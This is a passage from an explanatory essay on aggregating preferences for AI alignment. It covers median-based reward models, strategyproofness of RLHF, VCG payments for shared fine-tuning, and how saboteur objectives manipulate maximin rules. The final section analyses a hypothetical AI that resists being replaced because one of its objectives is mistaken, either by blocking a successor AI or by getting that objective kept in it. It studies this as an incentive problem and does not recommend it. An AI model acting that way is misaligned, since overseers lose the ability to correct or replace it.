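The median rule does worse when there are only a few possible sites. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) considers a street with sites at 0, ½ and 1, where a person's value is 1 minus their distance from the library. If two people live at 0 and one at 1, the median rule puts the library at 0 and the third person gets a value of 0, while the middle site would give everyone ½. The paper proves that when sites are limited, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee any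 fixed fraction of the highest achievable minimum value. A developer choosing among a few finished models may face the same problem.

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to reward models:

1. Fit a reward function to each labeller's comparisons, with a confidence region around it.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights. Repeating this for every combination of reward functions in the confidence regions gives a set of possible medians.
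3. Choose the policy whose lowest value across that set is highest.

If five labellers give a feature weights of −2, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 2. The labeller with a weight of 4 would like the median to be higher, but reporting 400 would leave it at 2. Because the method estimates the weights from noisy comparisons, a labeller can still gain slightly by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove an upper limit on this gain, and the limit halves each time the number of comparisons per labeller quadruples.

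The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The second assumption excludes the cases behind the 1/*k* result, in which choosing one response means giving up the rest. It would also fail if, say, more detailed answers were always longer. The proof also requires each labeller's comparisons to cover every kind of policy that a lie might lead to, not only the good ones.

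The paper also gives a bound on how far the chosen policy falls short of the best average. With *d* features, *k* labellers and *n* comparisons from each, it is roughly

**√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)**

Adding labellers shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. Ignoring constants, 100 labellers would each need well over 10,000 comparisons per feature for the second term to be small.

The first term also relies on the median being close to the average, which holds if the labellers' weights are spread symmetrically. If 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −5, the median is 1 and the average is −1.4, however many labellers there are. The method would then push the feature in the wrong direction. The method is a theoretical proposal. Its pessimism protects against errors in estimating people's preferences, but it doesn't protect the 40% who gave the feature a negative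 weight.

### When ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooling everyone's comparisons, as ordinary RLHF does, can be strategyproof in a special case. It too assumes that preferences are weighted sums of known features. It also assumes that the model faces the same choices in use as in training, and that the model picks each response about as often as the fitted preference model predicts.

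Such a model gives each person the same expected welfare as a lottery that draws a random labeller for each question and copies their choice. If honest labellers always choose the response they prefer, nobody gains by lying. A lie changes the outcome only when the lottery draws the liar, and it then selects a response the liar likes less.

When labellers' choices are noisy, honest labelling is no longer the best strategy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who values response X at 1 more than response Y picks X 73% of the time. If one labeller in ten always picks X instead, the trained model will produce X about 2.7 percentage points more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating in this way always helps the labeller, and that exaggerating more always helps more. This dishonesty is mild, since the labeller is only choosing more consistently than the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

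The result doesn't cover a model that looks for the response with the highest pooled reward. That reward follows the Borda score, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this gives people another reason to misreport. In the earlier example, 60% of users ranked A first, the compromise C second and B third, the other 40% had the opposite order, and A won with a score of 60%. If the 40% pretend to prefer C to their real favourite, B, then C beats B every time and its score rises from 50% to 70%. C then wins, which the 40% prefer to a win for A.

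Even where the lottery over labellers is strategyproof, it can be arbitrarily wasteful when a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. But for chatbot responses, some people did worse than they would have with a model that chose at random.

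Maximin would protect those people, but it also encourages misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that maximin amounts to maximising a weighted sum, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the guaranteed minimum. People's own reports determine who gets the extra weight.

### Charging for influence

Payments can make lying unprofitable when the goal is to maximise a sum. In the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, each person pays the loss their report causes everyone else. In the table of three options, the second has the highest total, 8. Without person 2, the mechanism would have chosen the first option, which is worth 5 to person 1 instead of 4, so person 2 pays 1 and keeps a net value of 3. If person 2 lies to get the third option, they pay 3 and keep only 2.

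*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of a single language model. The training rule maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. All rewards are at least 0, and the provider rescales each group's rewards so that either the highest is 1 or they add up to 1.

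Without payments, a group that values three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0.2 can gain by reporting 0 for the last. With a KL penalty, the model then produces that response less often and the other two more often, in the same proportion to each other, which the group prefers. Sun and colleagues prove that a group can gain from this kind of lie whatever the other groups report, and that VCG-style payments make it best for groups to be honest about both their preferences and their size. Experiments with real language models supported both results, but they don't show that any group actually lies.

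Payments cannot do the same for maximin in general. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) explains why. Suppose there are at least three options, people's values can be any numbers, and the rule can select any of the options. Payments can then make the rule strategyproof only if it maximises a weighted sum of people's values plus a fixed bonus for each option. Maximin is not such a rule, because adding 10 to all of one person's values can change what maximin selects but never changes which option has the highest weighted sum plus bonus.

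The theorem doesn't apply when values are more restricted, but worst-case goals are difficult there too. In a well-known scheduling problem, the owners of several machines report how long each task would take on their machine, and the goal is for the last machine to finish as early as possible. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023) shows that with *n* machines, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a finishing time less than *n* times the best possible, even with payments. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (2026) proves that for randomised rules, the corresponding limit is (*n* + 1)/2 times the best possible. With ten machines, the worst-case finishing time is therefore at least 10 times the best possible under a deterministic rule and at least 5.5 times under a randomised one.

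### One objective against the rest

An objective that is hard to satisfy can distort a worst-case rule even if nobody lies. In the earlier example, an AI with ten hours to divide between two objectives spent nine on the one that was harder to raise. If nothing can raise that objective, work on the other doesn't improve the lowest value.

One reader of Taylor's 2015 proposal suggested a rule that starts close to an average and approaches maximin only as the AI's resources grow. Another wondered whether a soft minimum would help.

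Anyone who can add an objective to the set can stop the AI from acting at all, by adding one that assigns 0 to doing nothing and −1 to everything else. They can also choose which plan the AI follows. Suppose plan P is worth 10 under every existing objective and plan Q is worth 1. Adding an objective that scores P at −1 and Q at 1 makes maximin select Q. If every objective assigns 0 to the status quo, the person adding an objective can't make the AI do anything that lowers another objective in expectation, but they can take away nearly all of the gain.

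jimrandomh (2011) argued in *Value Stability and Aggregation*, an early essay on this problem, that a rule for combining values should survive a fault in any one of them. The faults include a missing value, one that shouldn't be there, and one whose numbers grow far too large. Adding the values together fails in the last case because the faulty value outweighs all the others. Letting each value veto actions, and shutting down if every action is vetoed, avoids this. But it fails in an emergency where shutting down is also harmful and there is no time to ask a person.

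Several remedies are possible. Suppose plan P scores 6, 5, 5, 4 and −100 under five objectives, plan Q scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, and doing nothing scores 0 under all of them. The fifth objective is the suspicious one:

| Rule | Plan P | Plan Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | −100 | 1 | Q |
| Maximin after dropping each plan's lowest score | 4 | 3 | P |
| Median | 5 | 3 | P |
| Average, with a weight of 1% on the fifth objective | 3.95 | 2.98 | P |
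| Maximin without the fifth objective | 4 | 3 | P |

Dropping the lowest score stops a saboteur who enters one objective, but not one who enters the same objective twice. Duplicates don't affect plain maximin, so trimming loses one of maximin's strengths. A saboteur would need three of the five places to control the median. But the median excludes the two lowest scores, however low they are, which defeats the purpose of a worst-case rule.

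Weights have no effect on maximin, so using them means moving to an average or to CVaR. Even with a weight of 1%, the fifth objective lowers P's CVaR over the worst tenth to −6.4, and Q still wins, so the scores also need a limit. The weights could also depend on people's records. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a scheme in which truthful workers gain more influence or payment over time. Such a scheme suits questions with a right answer better than questions of taste.

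None of these remedies distinguishes an objective entered to manipulate the result from one that reflects a real harm. If the fifth objective belongs to a group that plan P really would ruin, the numbers are the same, and every rule in the table except the first sacrifices that group. The developer therefore has to decide who may enter an objective, and why. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, annotators who provide evidence about some fact, and annotators who have their own authority as representatives of the public. A developer might reasonably discard an outlier that serves as evidence, but discarding a representative's objective takes away that person's say.

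Entry rules also matter for ordinary RLHF because, as Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, whoever recruits the labellers implicitly sets the weights. But one extra labeller among thousands changes little, whereas one extra entry under maximin can be enough to change the outcome substantially.

### Protecting a mistaken objective

The reader who suggested a gradual move to maximin also raised a problem with the AI's incentives. Suppose one objective in the set is a mistake, and the AI predicts that people will notice this and build a new AI without it. That would be a loss by the mistaken objective's standard, so the first AI has a reason to prevent the new one from being built, or to get the mistaken objective included in it.

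Taylor replied that the zero point already allows for this, because the status quo includes people building the new AI. The first AI therefore won't do anything worse for the new AI's objective than what would have happened anyway, as long as that objective is in the set.

The reply answers only part of the worry, as an example shows:

| What the first AI does | Mistaken objective | Right objective | Lowest value |
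|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevents the new AI | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| Helps to build the new AI | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Helps, but gets the mistaken objective included | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Maximin rules out outright obstruction, as Taylor said it would. But it selects the last row, in which the AI uses its help to keep the mistake in place. That row scores higher on the right objective than the status quo does, but much lower than if the AI had simply helped.

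Taylor's exception may matter more in practice. People often correct a machine because they have thought of something missing from its set of candidate objectives. If the right objective isn't in the set, the calculation leaves out the −5 in the second row, and preventing the new AI appears to bring only gains.

The worry and the reply are both informal arguments, unsupported by proof or experiment. Taylor's version of the rule that learns from signals might weaken the incentive, because it evaluates each objective assuming that objective is the right one. If people remove a right objective only 5% of the time, preventing its removal is worth 0.5 by that objective's standard, instead of 10. The AI would still have some reason to resist, and the less it trusted people's judgement, the stronger that reason would be.
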